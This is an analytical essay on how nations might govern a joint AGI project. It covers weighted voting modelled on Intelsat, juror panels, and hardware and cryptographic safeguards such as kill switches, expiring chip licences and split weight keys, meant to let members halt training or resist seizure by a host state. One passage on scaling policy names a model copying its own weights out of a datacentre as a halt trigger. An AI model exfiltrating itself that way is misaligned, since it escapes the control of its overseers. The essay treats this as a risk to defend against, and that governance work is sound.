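Such a member would not need to lie much. Where six of nine governments must approve each run, it needs only three others to vote with it, and some governments will usually have honest doubts about a new and poorly understood model. Its scientists would keep learning from the joint project's research in the meantime. Even if no secret project existed, suspicion of one could do harm. Members who believed that a government might be stalling would more easily dismiss a genuine warning from it, and any government that wanted to look loyal would be safest voting to continue.

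Brundage suggests that people chosen at random might make some of the decisions, because their only stake would be in humanity's future. Suppose a project draws 12 people from a large pool in which one in ten secretly serves a government that wants delay, and continuing takes eight votes. These agents could block the work by themselves only if at least five of them were drawn. The chance of that is about 0.4%, whereas in a council of governments the state with the secret project has a seat at every meeting.

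The calculation assumes that the pool of jurors is chosen honestly and that nobody interferes with them after the draw. A government that helped to compile the list could fill it with loyal citizens, and an authoritarian state could threaten a juror's family. The jurors would also depend on the project's own staff to explain the test results. Neither the United States nor China seems likely to let twelve strangers decide whether to halt its most important technology project. A jury seems more plausible for setting the acceptable level of risk in advance, when there is time to hear several sides, than for deciding at short notice whether to suspend a training run.

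Inspection would address the problem more directly. If members had to open their large datacentres to one another before they could vote, it would be harder to run a project in secret. The joint project would then need many of the same institutions and procedures as an international treaty on AI, and some people would prefer the treaty alone.

### Whether a joint project distracts from binding limits

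Some campaigners for such a treaty think a CERN for AI is a distraction. They argue that politicians are most likely to fund a new public laboratory that would try to catch up with the leading companies, stay a generation or more behind them and slow nobody down. They think a merger of the leading laboratories combined with a pause would do much more for safety, but that the laboratories' chief executives are very unlikely to agree to it. In their view, governments already know enough to act but lack enforcement and political will. They want governments to agree first on red lines that no developer may cross, and then to set up inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

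The best reply is that limits and inspections would not be enough. Brundage argues from the Iranian case, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, that an inspectorate could not by itself prevent international crises over AI. Inspectors can report that a country has broken a rule, but other governments still have to decide what to do about it. Even countries that obeyed the rules would have rival projects working just below the limit, and each country would have a reason to want it raised. A shared project would give these countries another way to get the benefits, and a lead that would let them wait.

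Demis Hassabis has also linked a pause to scientific collaboration. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing. He said he thought so, and added that he had always hoped developers would collaborate scientifically as AGI approached. This account comes from a newsletter reproduced in the New Savanna blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026).

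This reply works for MAGIC and for Forethought's plan, which would restrict frontier training outside the project. It is much weaker for the European and bridge-power plans, which include no such restriction. Popa-Fabre and colleagues themselves put the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75% and the EU's at 5%. If a project starting from that position voted to stop, most frontier training would continue elsewhere, and its members would bear the burden of the halt without gaining much safety. For those plans the objection seems right, at least about halting. They may still be worth pursuing for other reasons, such as independence from American suppliers.

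### What the plans offer against a host

Petropoulos and colleagues would concentrate sensitive work at one central facility and spread the rest among partner institutions and several computing hubs. For speed, they favour a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body for research partnerships, over a new treaty organisation like CERN. The EU's supercomputing body took this form and was running ten months after it was proposed. EU law would give the partners grounds to challenge an EU host that seized the facility, but a judgment would probably come long after the host had copied the weights. The plan's penalties go no further than expulsion, which would not recover the weights either. The plan might even strengthen a host's position, because it suggests that countries with computing hubs could pay for their own infrastructure. A government that had bought the chips could more easily claim to own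 them.

Brundage pays more attention to theft. He wants nobody to be able to remove the weights from a datacentre without a highly visible series of decisions involving many people. He would also divide technical secrets among teams, so that one defector could reveal only part of what the project knew. These measures would make it hard for a host to take the model quietly, but the host could still occupy the building and run the model there. The other members would at least find out quickly, though the plan doesn't say what they could do next.

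He would like the United States to lead the project from the start, and suggests that its National Security Agency might regularly test the defences. If the United States were also the host, the people who knew most about the weaknesses in those defences would work for the government most able to exploit them. He recognises part of this danger, warning that government help with security could lead to capture by the national security state. Testers from several member countries would reduce the risk, but each of those countries would then learn the weaknesses too.

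Popa-Fabre and colleagues propose a few core facilities, fewer than there are members, with some computing spread more widely. They want to rely as little as possible on datacentres in non-member countries or under foreign ownership, because whoever controls the machines could read the data, tamper with the models or cut off access. A member that hosted a core facility could do the same to its partners. They say better hardware security might one day make it much harder for a computing provider to exploit its physical access. They are discussing foreign providers, but the partners would need the same protection from the host.

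## Votes weighted by investment in an Intelsat-style venture

Each Intelsat member's votes depended on its stake in the satellite system. William MacAskill, the philosopher who wrote Forethought's plan, took Intelsat as his main model and named his project "Intelsat for AGI". At CERN, Portugal's vote counts as much as Germany's, although Germany pays far more. A government paying for half of an AI project would probably reject those terms.

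### Intelsat's first voting rules

Governments set up Intelsat in August 1964 under an interim agreement. The text, in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), lists 19 prospective members, each with a quota that fixed its share of the costs, ownership and votes. The United States had 61%, Britain 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, and the Vatican 0.05%. Negotiators based the quotas on estimates of international telephone traffic, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). They also counted domestic calls over more than two thousand kilometres, which raised the American quota because of places like Hawaii and Guam.

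Most decisions needed only a majority of the votes cast, so the United States could take them alone. For fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts and satellite launches, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5 percentage points. The United States therefore needed 12.5 points from other members, who together held only 39 and could not pass these decisions without it.

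The 15 European members together held 30.5 votes. If all of them refused, the United States could get at most 8.5 extra votes, from Canada, Australia and Japan. This was less than the 12.5 it needed, so the decision failed. For some urgent matters, such as launches for the first global system, the requirement fell to 8.5 if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Europe could therefore delay one of these launches for two months, but after that the United States needed only the votes of Canada, Australia and Japan.

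Europe's power to delay was also fragile. New members could acquire up to 17% of the votes, and everyone else's quota shrank in proportion. The American share could never fall below about 50.6%. But once newcomers from outside Europe held about 4.4%, the United States could get its 12.5 points without any European support. Selling shares to new members can therefore end an existing group's veto, even if the voting rules stay the same.

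Members who wanted to stop Intelsat's work would have had their best chance before a launch, because the list of important decisions included launches but not switching off a satellite already in orbit. The United States could have ordered or prevented a shutdown by itself. The order would have gone to Comsat, the private American company that managed the system. Comsat also cast the American votes, which gave it a majority on the committee that supervised its work.

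Intelsat's members took most decisions unanimously, so they seldom had to rely on weighted votes. The members of an AI project might also agree on most things, but they would need the formal rules if they disagreed about whether a training run was dangerous, especially if the largest investor wanted to continue.

### How the American share fell

The United States got favourable terms in 1964 partly by promising to renegotiate them. Everyone expected its technological lead to shrink, which would strengthen the Europeans' position later. The permanent agreement, which took effect in February 1973, capped any one member's votes at 40% and divided the excess equally among the other governors on the board.

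It also changed the requirement for important decisions, as the text published by the Japanese space agency JAXA shows. A proposal passed if it was supported either by at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes or by all but three governors, however few votes they had. On a board of 20, any 17 governors could therefore overrule the United States. Blocking a proposal required at least four governors with more than a third of the votes between them.

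A rule like this would suit an AI project whose smaller members wanted the power to halt it. On a board of nine governors, "all but three" means six, so six governments could order a training run to stop even if the largest investor had 40% of the votes and objected. On a board of 20 it means 17, which would be much harder to get, so the founders would need to reconsider the number if the board grew.

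Under the permanent agreement, the chairman decided whether a question was substantive or procedural, and therefore which voting rule applied. Two-thirds of the governors present and voting could overrule the chairman. Each governor had one vote for this purpose, so a large investor couldn't use its shares to reclassify a decision.

Votes depended on use of the satellites, so the American share fell as other countries used them more. An article from the Cato Institute put the American share at 23% in 1985. By 1996 it was 19%, still the largest single share, according to *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. It had risen to about 22% by 1999, according to the legal scholar Kenneth Katkin's *Communication Breakdown?* (2005). Intelsat's two other governing bodies gave every country one vote.

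The United States could still act alone. In November 1984 President Reagan decided that the national interest required satellite systems separate from Intelsat. The permanent agreement allowed Intelsat to object to a separate system that would cause it significant economic harm. In January 1985 Intelsat adopted a resolution urging its members not to take part in separate systems linking the United States and Europe. All 109 members except the United States supported the resolution. The American regulator authorised a competing system shortly afterwards, and an American company launched its first satellite in 1988.

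Intelsat never used its formal procedure to veto the American systems, and Katkin thinks it probably had no means of enforcing a veto. The United States had less than a quarter of the votes by then, but it had its own companies, rockets and regulator. In an AI project, a member with its own laboratories and datacentres could similarly continue the work at home after losing a vote on whether to halt it.

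### Shares and votes in Intelsat for AGI

The nine founding countries in MacAskill's proposal include the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to producing advanced chips. Taiwan is even more important, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely. China and Taiwan could both invest later, Taiwan under the name Chinese Taipei.

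The United States would have 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Countries "in good standing", which agree not to train frontier models without permission, would get 10% without investing. Half of that would be divided equally among them and half according to population. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to pay for successive training runs. Both countries and companies could buy shares, but only countries could vote.

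Every country with more than 1% of the investment would have a representative on the board. The eight smaller founders would together hold 15%, an average of just under 1.9% each, but MacAskill does not specify how they would divide it. If they divided it by the size of their economies, New Zealand would have about 0.2% and no seat. The Netherlands, home of the company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines, would be near the 1% threshold. Among the countries with only free shares, India and China might each have about 1%, and no other country would come close. It isn't clear that free shares would count as investment.

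Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority of votes. Since the other shareholders could never have more than 48%, the United States would win every ordinary vote. Major decisions would need two-thirds. These include choosing the company that develops AGI, setting limits on the values and instructions that guide the AI, deploying a model, releasing its weights, amending the treaty and enforcing its rules.

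The draft treaty leaves open which shares to count when working out two-thirds. The votes follow equity, but companies can own equity without voting, and some shares may remain unsold for years. The American share depends heavily on how the project treats them:

| Shares included in the total | American share | Enough for two-thirds alone? |
|---|---:|---|
| All of the equity, including shares without votes | 52% | No |
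| Everything except the free 10%, if governments buy all of the 23% | 57.8% | No |
| Everything except the 23%, because companies own it or nobody has bought it | 67.5% | Yes |
| Only the nine founders' shares | 77.6% | Yes |

If only shares with votes counted, the United States could take every major decision alone before the project had sold any of the 23%. It could do the same later if companies bought the whole amount, since its 52 points would be 67.5% of the 77 points with votes. Allied governments could prevent this by buying just two of the 23 percentage points. If companies bought the rest, the American share would be 65.8%, slightly below two-thirds. But if the free shares carried no votes either, the United States would reach two-thirds once companies owned 12 points.

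The allies do slightly better when all the equity is counted. The United States would need another 14.7 points to pass a major decision, and the other eight founders have 15, so the nine together could outvote all other shareholders with 67%. To block a major decision that the United States supported, the others would need more than 33.3 of their 48 points, or nearly 70% of all the votes outside the United States. The eight smaller founders would therefore need more than 18.3 points from other countries with voting shares, whether those countries bought the shares or received them free.

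The two versions of the plan also differ in how much power they give the smaller founders to block decisions. MacAskill's summary requires major decisions to have the support of two-thirds of the founding members as well as two-thirds of the votes. The draft treaty in his appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes. Under the summary's rule, the United States would need the support of five other founders, and any four founders could block a major decision even if their combined stake was tiny. Under the draft treaty, a major decision could pass even if all eight other founders objected.

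### Who could order a halt

The draft treaty's list of major decisions doesn't include stopping a training run, starting one or approving a budget. The list is only illustrative, so members could argue that a halt belongs on it. Under the list as written, though, a halt would be an ordinary decision. The United States could then order or block one alone, because the other members together would have only 48% of the vote.

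Adding halts to the list of major decisions would make it harder for an ally to stop a run, because a halt would then need two-thirds of the votes and the United States could still block it. The United States would also lose its power to stop a run alone, so the project would continue if most of its partners opposed a halt.

Making the start of each training run a major decision would help much more. A run could go ahead only if two-thirds of the votes supported it, so the allies could block it if they held more than a third. Under the extra requirement for founders, any four founders could also block it. The members could require new approval every month or at particular stages of training, in case a run became alarming halfway through. The United States would have to give up some of its freedom to continue, but the other members would not have to outvote it to stop a run in an emergency.

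Intelsat's original rules came closer to providing a right to halt than MacAskill's proposal does. The 1964 rules required some support from allies for launches and budgets. Like a launch, a frontier training run is expensive, members can plan it well in advance, and their best opportunity to object is before it begins. MacAskill kept a higher voting threshold for important decisions but did not include training runs among them.

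The allies would have some indirect influence, because choosing a company to develop AGI is a major decision and a large enough minority could delay the first contract. That minority could do the same for later models if each one required a new contract. Intelsat's committee had to approve every equipment contract worth more than $500,000, and these approvals were on its list of important decisions. But if one long contract covered several AI models, the members would vote only once, probably years before they knew what the later models could do.

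Deployment is another possibility, though MacAskill does not define the term. If it includes using a model inside the project to do AI research, a blocking minority could prevent one of the most worrying uses of a new system. If it means only release to customers, the project could use the model to help build its successor while members were still arguing about its release.

The allies might also withhold money, but this could backfire. Based on past trends, MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, so a 23% share of that cost would be $230 billion. If governments outside the founding group refused to buy shares because they objected to the next run, and companies bought all of those shares instead, the project would still get its money. If only voting shares counted toward the total, the boycott would also help the United States reach a two-thirds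 majority.

Even a successful vote to halt the joint project might not stop American training outside it. The list of major decisions includes neither approving an outside run above the 10²⁷ limit nor raising the limit. The United States could therefore vote to approve an American company's run while the joint project was suspended. The draft requires inspectors to verify that such a run doesn't enable the model to significantly automate AI research. The allies would have to rely on that inspection, because they couldn't outvote the United States on whether to permit the run.

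If the United States broke the rules, enforcement would be a major decision needing two-thirds of the votes. No provision would stop the United States from voting on its own case, and its 52% of the votes would be enough to block action against it. The plan includes kill switches and divided, encrypted model weights to protect the other founders from an American takeover, but these work outside the voting system.

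### A halt written into the scaling policy

Members could avoid some of these problems by agreeing in advance on when the project must stop. The draft treaty requires development to follow a "responsible scaling policy", which a supermajority of votes must approve. AI companies use such policies to specify which safeguards they need before training or using more capable models. A policy can require a pause if the safeguards are not ready.

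For example, the members might agree that a run must stop if its model can carry out several months of AI research without help, unless independent testers find that the model cannot copy its own weights out of the datacentre. The halt would then not require a new vote. The allies would have the most influence while the members were negotiating the policy, because they could withhold their support until it included a rule like this. This assumes that the United States did not already have two-thirds of the countable votes.

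That bargaining power depends on whether development could begin before the members approved a scaling policy, which the draft doesn't specify. If it couldn't, a blocking minority could insist on strict terms. If it could, the United States could use its majority to start the first training run while negotiations continued. The supermajority requirement would still let the allies block a bad policy, but it wouldn't let them stop training from going ahead without one.

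The members would also need to settle who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Testers might find that a model did seven weeks of research without help and one week with minor corrections. If the board decided by simple majority, the United States would have enough votes to rule alone that this did not meet the threshold. A panel of technical experts from several countries would make such a ruling harder, especially if training stayed suspended until the panel reported. The members would need to write the panel's powers into the policy and agree on how to appoint it.

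Changing the policy should require the same supermajority as approving it, although the draft doesn't spell this out. A large enough minority of allies could then prevent the United States from weakening the stop rule, and the United States could prevent the allies from strengthening it. Early wording would therefore be hard to change, which is a problem because tests become obsolete quickly. A test written into the policy in 2027 might suit that year's models but miss the dangerous abilities of models trained in 2029.

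The contractor would also have to obey an order to halt. In the Intelsat model, an outside company does the technical work, and MacAskill suggests Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind for an AI project. The contract could require the company to suspend work when the policy's conditions were met and forbid it to resume without the panel's permission. But if the US government ordered the company to continue, the company would have to choose between that order and its contract with nine governments.

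### American control and feasibility

The obvious objection is that this plan entrenches American control over the world's most important technology. Forethought presents this as a selling point, telling the United States that the plan would let it "entrench its dominance in AI". Most of humanity would have little influence. Countries that only followed the rules would receive some profits and at most a few votes, in exchange for giving up their own frontier training.

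The nine founders together would have 67% of the votes. One online commenter mistakenly attributed that two-thirds share to the Five Eyes alone and called the arrangement their permanent world dictatorship. If the smaller founders divided their 15% equally, the Five Eyes would have 59.5%. But if the 23% on sale didn't count, the United States alone would have two-thirds, so the commenter's basic worry was reasonable.

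MacAskill agrees that the arrangement underrepresents most of the world's population, but argues that the United States is essential to the project and probably wouldn't accept less influence. He thinks the most likely alternative is American domination without a joint project, through either private companies or their partnership with the government. The other founders would then have no formal say over how the most advanced AI was deployed or what values it had. Under his plan, they would at least have a chance to block some of those decisions, while American control of routine decisions would keep the project moving quickly.

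This is a good argument for joining if the alternative is exclusion, but a much weaker one for giving the United States sole control over halts. The United States accepted a 40% limit on its voting share at Intelsat and a share of about 9% at ITER, the international fusion project. Neither case shows that it would accept the same for AGI, because by 1973 Intelsat had already built the kind of satellite system that Washington wanted, and ITER is an experimental reactor with no immediate military use. But they suggest that American negotiators might consider a narrow limit, such as requiring allied consent for very large training runs, while keeping a majority on everything else.

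American control has one advantage for safety. If a president became convinced that a training run was dangerous, the United States could vote to stop it without first persuading Germany or Japan, and four small governments couldn't keep it going in the hope of larger profits. This benefit depends on who is president, however. The administration in office in late 2026 had shown little interest in new limits on AI, and under these rules its partners could not have forced it to halt a run.

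The plan's promise of later negotiations protects other countries less than Intelsat's did in 1964. MacAskill describes the treaty as temporary, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Intelsat's members expected American influence to decline as other countries developed their technology and used the satellites more, but creating AGI might make the United States far more powerful. Forethought's study of Intelsat acknowledges that growing dominance could make the United States less willing to trade away later influence. The proposed 52% American share also wouldn't fall automatically as other members' use grew, and the United States could block any amendment that reduced it. By the time the members renegotiated, they would already have decided whether to pause on the way to AGI.

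The allies would therefore do better to demand changes before signing. They have more to bargain with than Intelsat's European members had. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival satellite system, but realised they lacked the technology. The United States now depends on companies in other countries for advanced chips and the machines that make them. MacAskill suggests that other democracies form a coalition before approaching Washington, much as the Europeans negotiated together in the 1960s. A coalition that cared about the right to halt development could ask that each frontier run require approval, that the founders' extra vote be written into the treaty itself, and that there be a clear rule on which shares count.

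MacAskill has become more hesitant about whether a joint project is desirable. He now thinks it more likely that improvements in AI software alone would produce only a fairly muted intelligence explosion. He also gives more weight to the possibility that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Both changes weaken the case for a monopoly that exists largely to give its members time to pause. When he published the plan in January 2026, he called it work in progress, said he didn't currently plan to pursue that line of research further, and expected many of the plan's details to be wrong.

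## Kill switches and divided custody of weights and chips

A technical device can let a government halt development even if it has too few votes to do so. New Zealand might have only 0.2% of the votes in Intelsat for AGI, but if the project's chips needed a key from New Zealand's government to run, it could stop them as easily as the United States could. Forethought's plan has two such devices, kill switches and split weights, and a footnote suggests a third, in which each founder owns some of the chips. MacAskill gives each only a sentence or two. His draft treaty omits all three, so governments that signed it as written would accept the American majority without the protections he meant to go with it.

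### A switch that every founder can reach

The datacentres would have kill switches "which leadership from all founding members have access to". The wording leaves unclear whether any one of the nine leaders could shut the datacentres down, or whether several or all of them would have to act together. If all nine had to agree, the switch would be useless against a host, because its own leader could refuse.

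If one leader can halt the project alone, the project needs the continued consent of all nine founders, and a mistake by any one of their governments can stop it. Suppose each government has a 2% chance per year of using the switch wrongly, because of a false alarm, a bribe or a quarrel over profits. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 17%. If two leaders must act together, the chance of a wrongful halt falls to about 1.3%.

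A high threshold makes it more likely that too few leaders will act in time. Suppose the host has seized the datacentres, and each of the other eight leaders has a 70% chance of being willing and able to act in time. If they decide independently, there is a 99.9% chance that at least two will act, but only a 55% chance that at least six will. Real governments would not decide independently, and allies under the same American pressure might all hesitate. Still, two or three looks like a better threshold for a kill switch than the two-thirds that MacAskill uses for the weights.

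After a successful shutdown, the host would hold the buildings, many dead or locked chips, and any weights stored elsewhere. MacAskill himself doubts that the United States would accept the arrangement. An American president would have to let foreign leaders switch off half of the project's computers on American soil, perhaps during a war. Even a president who did not intend to seize anything could reasonably refuse.

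### Permission that runs out

MacAskill does not describe how the switch would work. A switch that waits for a stop signal could fail, because a chip's owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block the signal. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that the only reliable remote off-switch is a permission that expires unless somebody renews it.

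Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, details a design in which thousands of small circuits, spread across the chip, would each control some essential part of its work. Every circuit starts with an allowance of zero. It generates a random number and sends it to whoever authorises the chip's use, who returns a signed licence for that number. The circuit checks the signature and increases its allowance, which then falls with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit stops doing its part and the chip becomes useless. Ten thousand such circuits would take up about 0.5% of the area of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

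The signing key can be split so that several holders must cooperate to use it, and a joint project could give one part to each founder. If renewal needs six of the nine founders, any four can stop the chips by doing nothing. If the host could renew the licences alone, its partners could not use the switch to stop the chips.

The length of a licence also matters, because the host can keep working until it expires. Petrie suggests several days, which would leave time to repair a broken connection before honest users lost the use of their chips. In three days, a datacentre that needs nearly four months for a training run would complete less than 3% of it. With a one-month licence it would complete about a quarter, and with a three-month licence more than three-quarters. To stop a run halfway, the partners therefore need licences that last days. Even three days is a long time if the partners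 are worried about the host using a finished model, since using a model takes far less computation than training one.

Petrie designed the off-switch mainly to resist a secret group with no state backing and perhaps $1 billion to spend. He treats a government that openly tries to unlock chips in its possession as a more ambitious case, which would include a host country that seized the chips.

### Chips with different owners

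The researcher Lukas Finnveden suggested the variant in MacAskill's footnote. Each founder would own a fixed fraction of the chips and could destroy its share at any time if it thought others were breaking the agreement. MacAskill expects the United States to accept this more easily, presumably because no foreign leader could destroy American-owned chips.

The founders' power to halt would depend on what fraction of the chips each one owned, which the footnote doesn't give. If ownership matched the founders' equity, the United States would own about 78% of the chips and the other eight founders 22%. If all eight destroyed their chips, a run of nearly four months would take about five, assuming the remaining chips could keep working without them. One ally with an average share could delay the run by about three days. If each founder owned a ninth of the chips, the eight allies could extend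 the same run to nearly three years by destroying theirs, but the United States would be unlikely to agree to pay for half of the project and own only a ninth of the chips.

Using this power would also be expensive. In a project with $500 billion worth of chips, that average ally would destroy about $14 billion of its own chips to gain the three days. The cost would discourage both frivolous and serious use. The threat would be more believable if owners could lock their chips and later unlock them, rather than destroy them.

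The location of the chips matters just as much. If the American datacentres, with half of the project's compute, contained only American-owned chips, the allies could destroy only the chips in their own countries and none of those that the United States might seize. For the variant to guard against seizure, the founders would have to mix ownership at each site, putting German and Japanese chips in American buildings. A host that seized the project would then keep its own chips, any allied chips whose owners hesitated to destroy them, and the weights.

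### Splitting a secret nine ways

MacAskill mentions Shamir's secret sharing as one way to require two-thirds of the founders to decrypt the weights. The method divides a secret into shares so that any group of a chosen size can recover the secret and no smaller group learns anything about it.

A secret number, say 7, can be split among three governments so that any two can recover it. Someone picks a random step, say 4, and adds it to the secret repeatedly to get 11, 15 and 19. The United States receives 11, Britain 15 and Japan 19. If Britain and Japan compare their numbers, they see that they differ by 4. Britain's number is the second in the sequence, so they subtract 4 twice from 15 and get 7. Britain alone doesn't know the step, so the secret could be 7 with a step of 4, 5 with a step of 5, or many other numbers.

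The three shares lie on a straight line, and two points determine a line. To require six of nine, the project would use a curve that takes six points to determine:

*y* = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵

Here *s* is the secret, the five *a*'s are random, and each founder receives the value of *y* for a different *x* from 1 to 9. Real systems do this arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime, so any five shares are consistent with every possible secret.

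Each share of a split secret is as large as the secret, so the project would probably encrypt the weights and split the short key rather than the huge weights file. Each founder would then need its own copy of the encrypted file. Otherwise the host could keep the only copy and deny the others access to it, even though they held shares of the key.

The threshold also determines who can continue, because any six founders could open the model, with or without the United States. Since half of the compute would be in other countries, the allies could in principle decrypt the model and run it there without American consent. The United States would probably notice this during the negotiations. The project could address the problem by requiring two separate secrets, one that the United States holds and another that any four of the eight allies can reconstruct. Either the United States or any five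 allies could then keep the model locked by refusing.

If the host seized the datacentres while the model was encrypted, it would have only a file it couldn't read and its own share of the key. The protection is much weaker while the model is in use.

### Weights that are in use

Chips can run a model only when its weights are decrypted. MacAskill doesn't specify in his plan whether the founders consent once, when the project first decrypts a model, or continually while it is running. If they consent once, the host's staff could have a usable model from then on, and four founders who changed their minds could no longer stop its use by withholding consent.

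Training raises a further problem because it keeps changing the weights. The project could encrypt each saved copy automatically, since encryption doesn't require the founders' shares, and ask for six approvals whenever it needed to restart from one. But hardware faults often interrupt large runs. If the nine governments received such a request every day, they would soon delegate it to junior officials or to software, and their consent would become a formality unless whoever handled the requests had clear instructions on when to refuse.

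Continual consent would mean little unless the chips kept the weights hidden from their operators and lost access to them when permission expired. Part of this technology already exists and is called confidential computing. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes hardware that encrypts data before storing them in memory and decrypts them only for computation. Until recently this worked for single AI chips rather than large groups. Nvidia's Vera Rubin system, announced in January 2026, encrypts the connections among 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors in one rack, according to VentureBeat. A hundred thousand AI chips would fill about 1,400 of these racks, and the project would also need to protect the traffic between them.

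The partners would also have to trust the manufacturer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the security of Nvidia's H100 rests on keys fused into the chip when it is made. If the United States hosts the project, Nvidia is subject to the host's laws. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that two blocs of states that distrust each other could each supply a security processor. Every chip would contain both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs didn't match.

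Another approach is never to assemble the whole model in one place. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to divide a model into consecutive stages and give each participant only one. At short intervals, neighbouring stages apply random changes to their weights that cancel each other out. The model works as before, but parts collected at different times no longer fit together. In tests on models of about half a billion and one billion parameters, ten thousand of these changes had almost no effect on performance, and the method added 1.6% to training time. Turning mismatched parts into a working model by further training took at least 60% as much data as training one from scratch.

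These models are tiny by frontier standards, and the method assumes that no attacker controls more than a small share of the compute, which would not be true of a host with half of the chips. The project might restore some protection by keeping all copies of one or two stages of the model outside the host's territory, so that a seizure would yield only an incomplete model. Any country that held the only copies of a stage could then stop the run alone, and the others could continue only by retraining the missing part.

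### Chips that enforce a shared ruleset

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would combine several of these functions in one device. Petrie and colleagues describe a tamper-proof enclosure that holds each AI chip together with a guarantee processor, an auxiliary chip that controls everything going in and out. This processor can count the computation that goes into a model, encrypt the weights so that only approved chips can read them, and block work that breaks its rules. If anyone tampers with the enclosure, the device erases its secrets and can permanently disable the AI chip.

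The rules could limit the size of training runs or require several states to approve each large one. They could also require tests during training and block further work if the model crossed a capability threshold. A stop rule in the project's scaling policy would then take effect without a vote or the operator's cooperation. But Petrie and colleagues consider it a hard open problem to make these tests reliable against a determined developer.

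Whoever can change the rules has much of the power to halt. In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme, a set of "approvers", probably major states or groups of states, must all sign any change to the rules. A host that is an approver can therefore veto a new stop rule. The approver least worried about a risk decides whether the chips guard against it, and adding approvers makes it more likely that one is unworried. Partners who want a stop rule should insist on including it in the first version of the rules, before the host has a valuable training run to protect.

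Aarne and Petrie also discuss a "ratchet", under which the rules can only become more permissive. If the project began with a low limit on training, each larger run would need a looser rule, and any approver could refuse to sign it. Larger runs would therefore be blocked by default, as under MAGIC's requirement for proof of safety. They think a ratchet is often unsuitable, because governments may prefer to start with loose rules and tighten them as evidence accumulates.

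The scheme also allows a halt without any new rule, because each version of the rules expires, for example after three months. If the approvers cannot agree on a new version, some fraction of them can extend the old one. If too few sign the extension, the chips lock. The number of signatures needed for an extension is therefore as important as the rules themselves. With nine approvers, it works out as follows:

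| Signatures needed for an extension | Refusals needed to stop the chips | Can the host continue alone? |
|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 9 | Yes |
| 5 | 5 | No |
| 6 | 4 | No |
| 9 | 1 | No |

Aarne and Petrie mention both a single signature and a majority as possibilities. Requiring only one signature would prevent blackmail, but it would be a serious problem for a joint project because the host could renew its own permission indefinitely. Requiring all nine signatures would let one government threaten to shut down everyone's chips. They acknowledge that some people would welcome such a veto, on the grounds that development that could affect all of humanity should have the consent of every major party.

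They also consider a voting system in which a large majority could change the rules against one state's wishes. That majority could add a stop rule over the host's objection, but it could also slow down whichever chips or models one country relied on. They therefore expect powerful states, surely including the United States, to demand a veto. A realistic agreement would probably let the United States block new rules but not extend old ones on its own.

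### The state of the hardware in 2026

No government could have bought this system in 2026. In April of that year, Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale from ready for use to speculative. Ansari placed off-switches and flexHEGs in the category that still requires research and development. Approval of training runs by several parties was rated speculative, with no prototype and no settled answer to basic questions such as what happens when one signatory doesn't respond. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026) likewise reports that enforcement mechanisms are mostly policy proposals that engineers could not yet build.

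A forum post from early 2026, *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, reports that an early flexHEG prototype was successfully demonstrated in November 2024, but found no active projects since. It estimates that tamper-proof hardware would take three to seven years to develop, given good funding and cooperation from chip makers, and another three to five to install in all major datacentres. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development if leading chip companies do the work.

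A joint project would have an advantage over a worldwide treaty in needing to equip only its own chips. If development had begun at the end of 2026, the project would get its first suitable chips between mid-2028 and the end of 2030 on the faster estimate. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out, however, that older chips would keep running for years with few or no guarantees, and a host could use them to run any weights it obtained.

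Political support was also thin. In November 2026 the US Congress was still considering a bill that would require exported AI chips to reveal their location, a much simpler feature than an off-switch. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the semiconductor industry's trade association had called the requirement "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said that Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could meet it.

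Ansari proposes a lower standard that hardware could meet sooner. Inspectors would have to be able to tell afterwards that someone had tampered with the chips, but the chips would not have to withstand every attack by a state. This makes sense for a treaty between rivals, where proof of cheating gives the others a reason to respond. It offers little protection against a host that openly seizes the datacentres, because its partners would already know and could no longer send inspectors.

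### When the host declares an emergency

Suppose a run of 10²⁷ operations is two months old and about half finished. The American president declares a national emergency, and federal officers take over the project's datacentres in the United States, which contain half of its hundred thousand chips. They send the foreign staff home. The eight other founders object. The outcome depends on which device the project installed, assuming that it works as intended:

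| Device | Who must act or refuse | When the seized chips stop | What the host holds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill switch that one leader can use | One founder | At once | Disabled chips and any readable weights |
| Three-day licences that six founders must renew | Four founders | Within three days | Locked chips and any readable weights |
| Split key, with consent given once | Nobody can withdraw consent | They don't | Working chips and readable weights |
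| Split key, with consent renewed every three days | Four founders | They lose the weights within three days | Working chips and encrypted weights |
| Finnveden's variant | Each owner separately | Only the chips that allies own stop | The remaining chips and any readable weights |
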